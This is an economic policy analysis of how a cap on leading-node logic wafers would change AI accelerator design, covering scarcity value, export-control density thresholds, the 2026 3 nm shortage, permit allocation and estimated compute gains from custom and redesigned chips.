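Logic wafers are a small part of an accelerator's cost. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon spent $52.1 billion on AI chip components in 2025. HBM accounted for $31.5 billion, packaging for $8.3 billion, logic for $7.0 billion, and other parts, such as circuit boards, for $5.3 billion. Using 10 percent less logic silicon would have cut this spending by 1.3 percent, while using 10 percent less memory would have cut it by 6 percent. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip component cost shares*, logic stayed at 13 to 14 percent of spending from early 2024 to late 2025, while memory rose from 52 to 63 percent.

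Wafers were also easier to get than memory or packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) calls logic a softer constraint in those years, because AI chip designers could outbid the makers of phones, PCs and networking chips. AI chip designers therefore had little reason to save wafers by spending more on memory, power or engineering.

### The cost of compute under a cap

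A cap is binding if companies want more wafers than it allows. The cost of compute then depends on four quantities:

- w is the foundry's price for a wafer.
- R is the scarcity value of a wafer, which is what a buyer would pay above w for one more.
- k is the other costs of the accelerators made from one wafer, such as memory and packaging.
- f is the compute those accelerators supply.

Cost per unit of compute = (w + R + k) ÷ f

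R is a cost even for a company that pays only the foundry's normal price, because when the company uses a wafer for one chip design, it gives up the chance to sell the wafer or use it for another design.

Suppose a designer can choose between a standard chip, with values k₁ and f₁, and a denser but more expensive one, with values k₂ and f₂. The denser chip supplies cheaper compute if

(w + R + k₂) ÷ f₂ < (w + R + k₁) ÷ f₁

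which is the same as

R > (f₁k₂ − f₂k₁) ÷ (f₂ − f₁) − w

This example uses Epoch AI's median price of $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer. The four designers spent 6.4 times as much on other components as on logic in 2025, so k₁ is about $130,000. Suppose the standard chips from one wafer supply 100,000 TFLOP per second in FP8, close to the figure for a wafer of B200s, and the denser chips supply 130,000. The denser chips need more expensive memory and packaging, which raises their other costs to $195,000. They are then the better choice if R is above $66,667.

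| Scarcity value R | Standard chip ($ per TFLOP/s) | Denser chip ($ per TFLOP/s) | Wafer's share of the standard chip's cost, including R |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 13% |
| $66,667 | 2.17 | 2.17 | 40% |
| $200,000 | 3.50 | 3.19 | 63% |
| $400,000 | 5.50 | 4.73 | 76% |

The denser design adds 30,000 TFLOP per second for $65,000, or $2.17 for each TFLOP per second. Without a cap, no one would pay that much, because an extra wafer of standard chips supplies compute at $1.50. Under a cap, the company can't get an extra wafer, so the denser design pays off once buyers value compute at more than $2.17.

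Epoch AI's component costs leave out networking, host processors, cooling, power and buildings, so the true k is larger. The threshold stays at $66,667 if these extra costs rise in proportion to compute, because they then add the same amount per TFLOP per second to both designs. But if they brought k₁ to $400,000 and the denser design raised all of it by half, the threshold would rise to about $247,000. The extra costs are likely to rise faster than compute for a chip that gets its higher density from running faster and hotter, since it uses more energy for each operation.

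A denser chip may also require a one-time engineering redesign. If a new layout fits 10 percent more compute on each wafer and other costs per unit of compute stay the same, it saves a tenth of w + R for every wafer used. Without a cap, that is $2,000 per wafer, or $200 million for a company that uses 100,000 wafers. With R at $100,000, the saving is $12,000 per wafer, or $1.2 billion. A $500 million redesign would be worthwhile only in the second case.

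Large companies gain more from such a redesign because they can use it on more wafers. Epoch AI's estimates imply that NVIDIA used about 280,000 leading-node logic wafers in 2025, while AMD, Google and Amazon together used about 100,000. A cap could therefore give NVIDIA more reason than its competitors to pay for denser layouts, even though its chips are less specialised.

### How high the scarcity value could rise

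Sales of NVIDIA's H20, a version of the H100 slowed down for the Chinese market, give a rough idea of what a wafer can be worth. In 2025 IFP, an American think tank, put Chinese orders at 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion, or about $12,000 each. With the yields assumed for the H100, a wafer supplies about 47 H20s, worth $560,000. The components for those 47 chips, including the wafer, cost roughly $130,000 to $150,000, based on Epoch AI's estimates. NVIDIA therefore had more than $400,000 left from each wafer to cover research, software and profit.

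One more wafer would have been worth about that much to NVIDIA if it had enough of everything else and could have sold the extra chips at the same price. IFP says that several companies were willing to buy each chip NVIDIA made. Under a tight cap, R could therefore plausibly be well above the example's $66,667. A loose cap, set close to the number of wafers that companies would have bought anyway, would leave R near zero and hardly affect designs.

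R would also change as designers responded. If many companies switched to denser chips, the supply of compute would rise and its price would fall, which would make further increases in density less profitable.

### Japanese cars and the Alchian–Allen effect

Economists have known since the 1960s that a fixed charge on every unit of a good makes the better versions cheaper relative to the worse ones. This is called the Alchian–Allen effect, after Armen Alchian and William Allen, and the usual example is apples. If a good apple costs 10 cents and a poor one costs 5, the good one costs twice as much. Shipping at 5 cents per apple raises the prices to 15 and 10 cents, so for a distant buyer the good apple costs only 1.5 times as much.

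The scarcity value of a wafer works the same way. In the example above, the denser chips from one wafer cost 1.43 times as much as the standard ones when R is zero, but only 1.19 times as much when R is $200,000. They supply 1.3 times the compute, so they go from being a worse purchase than the standard chips to a better one.

Limits on car imports provide evidence of the effect. In 1981 Japan agreed, under American pressure, to limit its car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year. The limit applied to the number of cars, so a cheap car used up as much of the quota as an expensive one. In several papers in the 1980s, the economist Robert Feenstra used features such as weight and horsepower to separate improvements in the cars from price increases for the same car. He attributed about two-thirds of the initial price rise to better cars. Japanese trucks, which faced a percentage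 tariff instead of a quota, did not improve in the same way. That fits the theory, because a percentage tariff doesn't change the relative prices of cheap and expensive models.

Feenstra's results support the direction of the effect on chips but are weak evidence of its size or speed. Japanese carmakers could quickly ship more of the larger and better-equipped models they already made, whereas a chip designer might need years to develop a denser chip. American buyers could also choose American cars, which limited how much a place in the quota was worth. Under a worldwide wafer cap, the main substitute for a new accelerator would be an old one, so R could rise further.

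The analogy with carmakers is weakest on what counts as quality. Carmakers added whatever buyers would pay for, and chip designers would do the same. But buyers of accelerators pay for memory, software and reliability as well as peak speed, so a chip they value more might not supply more training compute per wafer.

### Export controls that penalise density

American export controls already use a measure close to compute density, but they restrict dense chips instead of encouraging them. The definitions appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The bureau (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, starts from a chip's total processing performance (TPP), the rating that the MIRI draft borrows: dense peak speed times bits per number. If a chip supports several number formats, the one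 with the highest TPP counts. A second measure adjusts for silicon:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in mm²

The rule covers GPUs, TPUs and other custom chips. The applicable area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, which TSMC has used since its 16 nm generation. The H100's performance density is 15,840 ÷ 814 = 19.5.

For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the thresholds create a stricter and a milder category of control:

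| TPP | Density that puts a chip in the stricter category | Density that puts a chip in the milder category |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | None |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 5.92 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |
| Below 1,600 | None | None |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based its first controls on AI chips, introduced in October 2022, partly on how fast chips could exchange data, and did not use density. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links between GPUs. In October 2023, BIS rewrote the thresholds in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new density thresholds were meant to close a loophole that a limit on each chip's total speed would have left. SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* explains that under such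 a limit, a buyer could have connected many small, efficient chips into a supercomputer.

NVIDIA adapted within weeks. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* on 9 November that the company already had samples of three new GPUs for China, the H20, L20 and L2, and would start mass production within a month. Asia Times put the chips' performance densities at 14.9 to 26.8 percent of the H100's.

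IFP gives the H20's peak speed as 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. The H20 uses the same die as the H100 with fewer cores switched on. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Preps More Hopper AI GPUs For Chinese Market* (2023) lists its performance density as 2.9, below the threshold of 3.2. If NVIDIA had put the same compute on a die smaller than 740 mm², the H20 would have fallen into the milder category. The rule therefore gave NVIDIA a reason to keep a large die mostly for its area. A chip with a TPP of 4,700 would need more than 2,900 mm² of logic silicon to avoid both categories, which is more than three dies of the largest printable size.

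This used many wafers for little compute. At the yields assumed for the H100, 1.3 million H20s take about 28,000 wafers, while H100s with the same total peak 8-bit performance would take about 4,200. The true waste is smaller because NVIDIA can make H20s from dies with too many faulty cores to become H100s. IFP still argues that H20s used manufacturing capacity that could have gone to faster chips. Under a binding wafer cap, that trade-off would be much more severe.

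The H20 shows that a chip company will adjust a product to fit a numerical threshold, even if the product loses much of its compute. It is weaker evidence of how quickly designers could respond to a wafer cap, because switching off cores on an existing die takes weeks, but there is no comparably quick way to add multipliers to one.

A wafer cap also needs a different definition of area from the one in the export rule. Under the export rule, designers benefit when more area is counted, so leaving out older planar silicon prevents companies from lowering a chip's density by adding cheap dies. Under a wafer cap, designers would want less area counted, and the same exclusion would let them move circuits onto uncounted wafers.

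Recent American rules rely more on other measures. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) allowed case-by-case review of exports to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. It named AMD's MI325X as an example. That GPU has a TPP of about 20,900 and was already on the market, so the regulators probably fitted the threshold to the chip. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a November rule for data centres that serve Chinese companies. It applies above a combined TPP of 12 million, equal to about 760 H100s, regardless of how much silicon supplies the compute.

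### The 3 nm shortage of 2026

AI chip designers had trouble getting enough leading-node wafers in 2026, a partial test of how they might behave under a cap. *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (TechNode, 2026) reported in June that TSMC had raised its 3 nm capacity to 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month but still could not meet demand. That capacity was 20 to 30 percent higher than Epoch AI's estimate of output at the end of 2025. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) described NVIDIA and other AI chipmakers in July as still short of wafers and packaging.

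The expected price rise of 15 percent would add about $3,000 to a $20,000 wafer, far too little to make the denser chip in the earlier example worthwhile. But the price probably understates the scarcity value, because TSMC does not simply sell to the highest bidder. Morgan (2026) reports in *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* that TSMC asks its customers, and their largest customers, how many chips they need, and then makes its own estimate. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he believed what each customer told him, but that their answers taken together were not the truth.

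The companies that gained wafers were not necessarily those with the densest chips. Chen reported in September that NVIDIA and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity. AWS's chip design unit, Annapurna Labs, had gained 3 nm capacity after sending TSMC more AI chip designs to manufacture, yet AWS's Trainium3 has a lower FP8 density than Google's Ironwood, which uses the same family of nodes. Broadcom, Google's main partner on TPUs, still needed more wafers in December, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity*. This is only loose evidence about density, since Broadcom also has other customers and AWS's new designs may be denser than Trainium3, but it suggests that order volume and a company's relationship with TSMC matter more than compute per wafer.

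There is no clear sign that the shortage changed any designs, and it is too early to expect one. Well before the shortage, companies had settled the main features of the chips that reached production in 2026. Google's separate training and inference chips save silicon, but Google must have started work on them before the shortage.

Companies also had ways to get more wafers, which a cap would block. Morgan reports that TSMC was converting 5 nm production lines to 3 nm and had added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona. AMD moved its newest accelerators to 2 nm. Chen found that some demand was spilling over to other foundries. A designer who expects a shortage to end has little reason to start a redesign that will take years, but under a permanent cap the same designer would have time to benefit from it.

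### Profit per wafer

A company under a cap would try to earn the most profit from each wafer, which may not mean supplying the most training compute. This is the main objection to the idea that a cap would push designers towards higher density. If p is the price buyers pay per unit of compute, then

Profit per wafer = p × f − k − w

The model above compared two chips with the same p, but real chips sell at different prices. Suppose a wafer of training chips supplies 130,000 TFLOP per second and sells for $4 per TFLOP per second, or $520,000. After $195,000 of other costs, $325,000 is left to pay for the wafer and provide a profit. A wafer of inference chips with faster memory supplies 70,000 TFLOP per second but sells for $8 per TFLOP per second, or $560,000. After $210,000 of other costs, $350,000 is left. The company would make the inference chip, and the wafer would supply 46 percent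 less peak compute.

The H20 shows that buyers will pay for more than peak speed. It has 15 percent of the H100's peak 8-bit speed, but Patel and colleagues found that it was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at running large language models, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth. IFP cites an analysts' forecast that inference would use 4.5 times as much compute as training by 2026. If that is roughly right, most buyers of capped wafers would care more about inference than training.

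High margins could have a similar effect. On the earlier estimates, a wafer of Google's Ironwood TPUs has about twice the peak compute of a wafer of B200s. If non-wafer costs per TFLOP per second are the same for both, NVIDIA could outbid Google for a wafer only if its price per TFLOP per second exceeded those costs by more than twice as much as Google's did. NVIDIA might be able to charge that much to customers who depend on its software. For chips that Google uses itself, the relevant price is what the compute is worth to Google, which could be as high as NVIDIA's price.

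The objection is strong, but it mostly concerns which types of chip companies would make. Within each type, a cap would still make density more valuable, so an inference chip with 10 percent more useful speed per wafer would also earn more. Prices would also limit the shift away from training. As more wafers went to inference chips, inference would become cheaper and training compute more expensive, until training chips were equally profitable. A cap would mainly cut whichever use buyers were least willing to pay more for, and it isn't obvious that this would be training.

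Inference chips can also help with training. IFP notes that developers use them to generate training data and to run reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the best ones. IFP also thinks Tencent may have trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s, though the instructions Tencent published cover only fine-tuning. A shift to inference chips would therefore reduce training by less than the chips' peak speeds suggest.

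### Dividing the wafers

If a government capped only the total number of wafers, TSMC would decide who gets them, as it does now. It could raise its price until demand matched the cap and collect the scarcity value, or it could keep its price low and choose among its customers.

The government could make the scarcity value visible by auctioning permits, each good for one wafer. Designers would then pay R for every wafer they used. At an R of $100,000, permits for the roughly 380,000 leading-node wafers that the four designers used in 2025 would raise $38 billion a year. The permits would go to the companies that expected the most profit per wafer, including start-ups with an unusually dense design and enough money to bid. A rich company might also buy permits to keep wafers from its competitors, so the government would probably need to limit how many each bidder could hold.

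Governments could instead give out free permits according to each company's past share. Japan divided its car quota among manufacturers largely in this way. NVIDIA would receive almost three-quarters of the permits that went to the four main designers, worth about $28 billion a year at the same R. If companies could resell their permits, the incentive to raise density would be as strong as in an auction, because NVIDIA could have sold each permit it used for $100,000. If they could not, each company would still want more compute from its own wafers, but a company with a much denser chip could not expand, and a new company would get no wafers. Governments would also have to base the shares on a past year. Otherwise, companies would claim a larger share by ordering extra wafers before the cap began.

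The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, is a recent precedent for government assignment. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that the rule gave most countries a quota of about 50,000 H100-equivalent GPUs, with further routes for approved data centres. The rule did not make clear how BIS would choose between companies if they applied for more than was left of a country's quota, and CSIS warned that any choice would affect competition. Because the quota might run out before a sale was complete, CSIS expected companies to apply before their orders were final to hold a place. BIS would then have had trouble tracking how much quota remained. These problems are only predictions, because the government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026.

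Officials assigning wafers could give more of them to companies whose chips supply more compute per wafer. This would strengthen the incentive to design dense chips, but it would require an official measure of compute per wafer, and designers would adjust their chips to score well on it. If the measure used peak speed in the narrowest number format, companies would have reason to add FP4 circuits even where training gained little from them. A measure based on real training runs would be harder to exploit, but officials would have to test every new chip, and the results would depend on each company's software as well as its chips.

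## How far designs could shift and how much compute it would add

In response to a wafer cap, companies could get more compute per wafer by moving wafers from GPUs to existing custom chips or by designing new chips that do more training with the same silicon. The estimates below are rough and assume that the cap counts all logic wafers equally, so companies gain nothing by moving circuits to older nodes.

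### Moving wafers to existing custom chips

Suppose GPUs hold a share s of the capped wafers, and the chips that replace them supply a fraction g more sustained compute per wafer. Then

Increase in total compute = s × g

Epoch AI estimates that the four main designers used about 10 percent of the world's 3 to 5 nm wafers in 2025. NVIDIA alone used 7.4 percent, which is about 74 percent of the four designers' wafers. If g is 20 percent, replacing all of NVIDIA's GPUs would increase the four designers' total compute by 0.74 × 0.20, or about 15 percent. This assumes that the other designers' wafers each supply as much compute as NVIDIA's. If they already supplied 20 percent more, the increase would be 14 percent.

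NVIDIA's share of AI wafers is probably falling. *谁在抢CoWoS？*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that the bank UBS expects cloud AI products to take 72 percent of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2027, and NVIDIA 30 percent. That would give NVIDIA 42 percent of the 3 nm wafers used for cloud AI. This figure leaves out chips on other nodes and includes some server processors, so it is only a rough guide to s.

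The value of g is harder to settle. A calculation by SemiAnalysis, which The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports, adds some evidence on the newest chips. It finds that a quarter of the 3 nm wafers now used for smartphones could make about 700,000 of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million TPUs. If the TPUs were 8ts, Google's fastest, their combined FP4 peak would be:

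1.5 million × 12,600 = 18.9 billion TFLOP/s

The Rubin GPUs would reach:

700,000 × 35,000 = 24.5 billion TFLOP/s

The TPUs would have 23 percent less peak compute than Rubin GPUs made from the same wafers. But if the share of peak compute they achieved in training were a third higher than Rubin's, as SemiAnalysis assumes for Ironwood relative to Blackwell, they would provide 3 percent more training compute. If the 1.5 million TPUs were Ironwoods instead, they would have over 40 percent less FP8 compute than the Rubin GPUs.

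The table applies several values of g to NVIDIA's share in 2025 and to the forecast for 2027.

| Replacement | Basis for g | g | Change in total compute, s = 74% | Change in total compute, s = 42% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 for H100 | Midpoint of estimated BF16 peaks | −33% | −24% | −14% |
| TPU 8t for Rubin | Chip counts above, FP4 peaks | −23% | −17% | −10% |
| TPU 8t for Rubin | As above, with TPU utilisation a third higher | +3% | +2% | +1% |
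| Central estimate | Midway between the rows above and below | +20% | +15% | +8% |
| TPU v4 for A100 | Estimated 16-bit peaks | +36% | +27% | +15% |
| Ironwood for B200 | Lowest ratio of the sustained FP8 estimates | +40% | +30% | +17% |

Ironwood's lead over the B200 could be much larger than 40 percent, but part of it comes from TSMC's 3 nm process rather than from custom design, and NVIDIA gets the same benefit with Rubin. The central estimate of 20 percent is reasonable for Google's chips but generous for custom chips as a group.

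If g is negative, the wafers would probably stay with NVIDIA under a cap, so the gain from moving them would be zero rather than negative. Companies would have little reason to move scarce wafers to a chip that yields less compute per wafer, unless that chip earned more profit for other reasons.

### Redesigning chips to save wafers

A new design could save silicon by leaving out general-purpose logic. NVIDIA does not disclose how much of a GPU's area training could do without. For a sense of scale, Google gave 5 percent of TPU v4 to SparseCores, and NVIDIA removed most double-precision circuits from Blackwell Ultra. If a designer freed 7 percent of a die and filled it with the same mix of multipliers, memory and wiring as the rest, compute would rise by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.93, or 8 percent. Freeing 3 percent would add 3 percent, and freeing 13 percent would add 15 percent.

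Making separate chips for training would save some more area. Google's TPU 8i, for running models, has 256 MB more on-chip memory than the 8t, the training chip. A memory cell on TSMC's 3 nm process takes up about 0.021 square micrometres, so 256 MB of cells covers about 45 mm², or perhaps 70 mm² with supporting circuits. Removing that memory would free about 8 percent of the area of a single die near the lithography limit, or about 4 percent of the area of a pair of such dies. A company that already makes separate training chips would gain nothing from this change.

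More power would probably help most. On the earlier estimates, 40 percent more power gives 12 to 40 percent more speed, depending on how close a chip already is to its top clock speed. The electricity has to be available, though, and *Google scales TPU systems to 1 million chips* (Lin, 2026) describes power as the bottleneck for Google's largest systems.

| Change | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
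| Less general-purpose logic | 3% | 8% | 15% |
| Separate training chips | 0% | 4% | 9% |
| More power and cooling | 5% | 15% | 40% |
| All three, multiplied together | 8% | 29% | 75% |

These percentages are judgements based on the chips compared earlier. The central case would need roughly 30 to 70 percent more power per wafer, because extra multipliers use power and a faster clock may need a higher voltage. The high case requires everything to go well at once.

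Individual companies have made larger gains than those in the table. Google, for example, doubled its chips' peak speed with Trillium, though much of that gain was catching up with the H100. AWS could probably make a similar jump with Trainium, but this would add little to total compute because NVIDIA uses most of the wafers.

The table leaves out gains from newer nodes and narrower number formats, which companies pursue with or without a cap.

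### Combining the two estimates

The gains from moving wafers and from redesign overlap, so multiplying their central estimates (1.15 × 1.29 = 1.48) counts some improvements twice. A TPU's advantage over a GPU already includes the benefit of leaving out GPU circuits, and the 8t is already a separate training chip. Once wafers have moved to chips like these, redesign adds only the gain from extra power.

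If NVIDIA kept all its wafers and the whole industry redesigned its chips, compute would rise by about 29 percent in the central case. If all of NVIDIA's wafers went to custom training chips, and every chip then received more power, compute would be multiplied by 1.15 × 1.15 = 1.32, an increase of 32 percent. With NVIDIA's forecast share for 2027, the increase would be about 25 percent. The high estimates are 75 to 81 percent. The low estimate is 8 percent, because companies would not move wafers to a worse chip.

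A gain of around 30 percent is small compared with the industry's current growth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that pace, it grows 30 percent in less than four months and 80 percent in about eight. The gain would also happen only once. If a government expected a 30 percent gain, it could set the cap about a quarter lower to allow the same compute.

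### Memory and packaging

A company that moved wafers to a custom chip would also need HBM and packaging for it, and NVIDIA had most of both in 2025. Epoch AI estimates the following shares of world supply. Amazon's share of packaging is the total minus the other three.

| | 3 to 5 nm logic wafers | CoWoS packaging | HBM, by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 7.4% | 58.5% | 69% |
| Google | | 13% | 8% |
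| AMD | | 9% | 7% |
| Amazon | | 7% | 6% |
| All four | 10% | 87% | 90% |

A separate Epoch AI summary puts the four designers' share of logic at 12 percent. It assumes a longer delay between making a wafer and selling the chip, so it divides by the supply from an earlier date, when supply was smaller.

The tightest component shifted from CoWoS to HBM during 2025. The four designers used 99 percent of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter, but only about 84 percent in the last quarter, after TSMC expanded it. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97 percent in the last quarter of 2025.

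Smaller compute dies make the memory problem worse. By the earlier area and yield estimates, a wafer yields about 44 to 55 Ironwoods but only 22 to 24 B200s. Both accelerators carry 192 GB of HBM, so a wafer of Ironwoods needs about twice as much memory, along with about one and a half times as much packaging area. If HBM were the limit instead of logic wafers, replacing B200s with Ironwoods would add only about 3 percent to total FP8 compute, because each Ironwood's peak is only that much higher.

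Shortages of HBM and packaging matter most under a loose cap. If governments instead allowed half as many AI logic wafers as companies used in 2025, that year's HBM supply would be enough to give each wafer twice as much memory as before, and packaging capacity would also be plentiful. A tight cap would therefore remove the shortages that now hinder smaller, denser chips, at least until suppliers cut their capacity to match.

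Morgan Stanley forecasts that demand for CoWoS packaging will rise from 1.38 million wafers in 2026 to 2.68 million in 2027, while NVIDIA's share falls from 56 to 45 percent, according to the same article from 华尔街见闻. AMD's demand would quadruple, but that increase may include chips other than AI accelerators, since *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) links it to demand for processors that support AI agents.

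CoWoS supply may barely meet demand in 2027. TSMC's chief executive called capacity "extremely tight" in July (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). UBS expects the industry's monthly capacity to grow from 160,000 wafers at the end of 2026 to 250,000 a year later. If growth is steady, that would supply about 2.46 million wafers in 2027, just under the 2.48 million that UBS expects customers to want. Another forecast in the article is for a shortfall of about 700,000 wafers.

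Logic wafers have also become scarce, as *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) described in March. The Decoder reports that AI takes just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and should take 86 percent in 2027. UBS puts the 2026 share at 35 percent, probably because it counts fewer kinds of chip as AI. Many of the wafers AI companies are gaining used to go to phone makers. The Decoder reports that weak demand for phones is freeing 3 nm capacity for AI chips, and UBS expects Apple's share of TSMC's 3 nm capacity to fall from 38 percent in 2026 to 14 percent in 2027. After that, phone makers will have far fewer wafers left for AI companies to take over.

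### Four years from design to volume

Switching wafer production from one finished design to another could take less than a year. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC completes a logic wafer about ten weeks before the finished accelerator goes on sale. Packaging could take longer to adjust because new equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026).

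A new design takes much longer. *Google AI Infrastructure Supremacy* (Patel, Cozma and Wong, 2023) puts the time from chip development to large-scale deployment at about four years. If a cap began in early 2027, the first chips designed from the start to save wafers would arrive in volume around 2031. *TPU成雲端AI晶片市場二把手 聯發科拚上位ASIC獨家供應商* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that Google releases chips yearly. This is compatible with a four-year timeline because several teams can work on successive chips at the same time. Before then, companies could raise power limits and revise chips already in development.

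During those four years, AI models may change in ways the designers did not expect. In Google's data centres, for example, use of convolutional networks, which mostly process images, grew quickly from 2016 to 2019 and then declined. Transformers completely replaced recurrent networks, an older type of language model.

TPU v4i, which Google designed only to run models, is a clear example of a chip that models outgrew. It could not run PaLM, Google's best language model at the time, probably because it had too little memory. PaLM's 540 billion weights take up 540 GB at one byte each, and a v4i has 8 GB of HBM. Google would have had to split the model over at least 68 chips, and the links between them were not built for such large groups. The larger TPU v4, which Google designed for training, could run PaLM, even though its designers could not have planned for such models either.

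The risk that models will change reduces the expected benefit of specialisation. Suppose a specialised chip supplies 20 percent more compute than a GPU if models stay similar, but 40 percent less if they change. The specialised chip is the better choice only if the chance of such a change is below one in three. A wafer cap would not reduce this risk, and it would make a failure harder to recover from, because the company could not order more wafers to replace the chips.

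Training chips are less exposed to changes in models than TPU v4i was. All the leading types of model still depend on large matrix multiplications, and a training chip needs enough memory and fast enough links to handle big models anyway. The greater danger is fixing the proportions of compute, memory and bandwidth too tightly, for example by cutting HBM bandwidth just before models begin to need more of it.

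### The cost of changing software

Most AI developers write their training code for NVIDIA's CUDA platform. Ordinary model code can often run on a TPU or Trainium after modest changes, because frameworks such as PyTorch and JAX support several types of chip. Making the code run fast takes the most work. Large labs write their own routines for the operations that take the most time, and they tune how they split a model across thousands of chips. Engineers have to redo much of this for a new chip, then check that long training runs still behave as they did before.

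Poor tuning can easily cancel the benefit of a denser chip. If g is 20 percent, a run that loses a sixth of its utilisation after moving from GPUs gets no more training from each wafer than before.

The cost of the move is mostly fixed, so it matters less to a company that uses many wafers. Suppose moving its training costs a lab $500 million, an invented figure, in engineering and delayed research. By the same calculation as in the earlier redesign example, 20 percent more compute per wafer is worth $24,000 per wafer if the scarcity value is $100,000, so the lab would break even at about 21,000 wafers. With no scarcity value, the saving would be only $4,000 per wafer, and the lab would need 125,000 wafers to break even.

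Only a few companies train on that scale, but they do much of the world's frontier training. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic wanted at least 1 million TPUs, which Anthropic and Google confirmed in October 2025. If they were all Ironwoods, they would take about 18,000 to 23,000 wafers. Anthropic has since arranged for about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. SemiAnalysis also names Meta as a large TPU customer. For companies like these, software slows the move to custom chips but does not prevent it. A developer with a few thousand GPUs would probably stay with NVIDIA. AI tools that write and tune code may gradually lower the software barrier for both large and small developers.

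### NVIDIA's own specialised GPUs

NVIDIA could respond to a cap by making its GPUs more specialised, which would let its customers get more training compute from each wafer while keeping their software. Both NVIDIA and AMD have already started to specialise their GPUs.

NVIDIA also has an advantage in selling a training-only chip. As Patel, Cozma and Wong pointed out in 2023, NVIDIA offers many versions of its products to a large and varied market. Google had avoided doing so because each additional version splits its machines into smaller pools, some of which sit idle while others have long queues. Google has since accepted that drawback by separating the 8t from the 8i, but NVIDIA can spread the cost of an extra design over more wafers and buyers.

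A cap could therefore make chips more specialised without giving custom chips a larger share. In the central estimates, this would add 29 percent more compute, almost as much as the 32 percent from moving all of NVIDIA's wafers to custom designs. Which company made the denser chips would matter little to someone setting a cap. It would matter more to a regulator trying to predict compute from the market shares of GPUs and custom chips, because those categories would be even less useful for predicting compute than they are now.

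### The shift that is happening anyway

Custom chips are gaining share quickly without a cap. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, up about 65 percent from the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI, which had estimated 441,000 for the first quarter. Their total compute grew faster, doubling to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, because more of them were newer models. Other companies are following Google. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported in September that Broadcom had started shipping OpenAI's first chip.

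JP Morgan forecasts that custom chips will rise from 41 percent of AI accelerators shipped in 2026 to 54 percent in 2027 and 55 percent in 2028 (李, *摩根大通：定制芯片2027年出货占比将超GPU*). These are shares of chips shipped, and a custom chip usually contains less silicon than a GPU. If every custom chip used as much of a wafer as the TPUs in SemiAnalysis' calculation, and every GPU as much as a Rubin, custom chips would use about 25 percent of AI accelerator wafers in 2026 and 35 percent in 2027.

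Forecasts for later years vary too much to rely on. TechRepublic's *Alphabet Emerges as Nvidia’s Biggest Threat in a $900B AI-Chip Race* cited a Morgan Stanley estimate of 7 million TPUs in 2028. In July 2026, TechSpot reported a forecast from the financial company Fubon of 12 to 15 million ninth-generation TPUs by 2028, compared with 12.4 million NVIDIA GPUs that year. TechSpot labelled its article a rumour, and Fubon's analysts doubted that TSMC alone could supply so many. The ninth-generation TPU will have four compute dies, so each TPU will use far more silicon than today's.

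JP Morgan says companies are moving to custom chips for better performance on particular workloads, lower power use, cheaper text generation and less dependence on GPU suppliers. These reasons have little to do with wafers. Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) reports a similar view from the research company TrendForce, which expects Meta to deploy many more of its own chips in 2027 to cut costs and run models more efficiently. The companies are also still buying GPUs. TrendForce expects AWS, for example, to keep installing NVIDIA's GB300 systems while it ships more Trainium chips.

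An estimate of a cap's effect should exclude wafers that would have moved to custom chips anyway. If NVIDIA would have held 42 percent of AI wafers in 2027 without a cap, and the cap led companies to move half of those, the extra compute from reallocation would be 0.21 × 0.20, or about 4 percent. Most of the gain from the cap would then have to come from redesign and extra power, and many of the redesigned chips would not reach data centres until around 2031.
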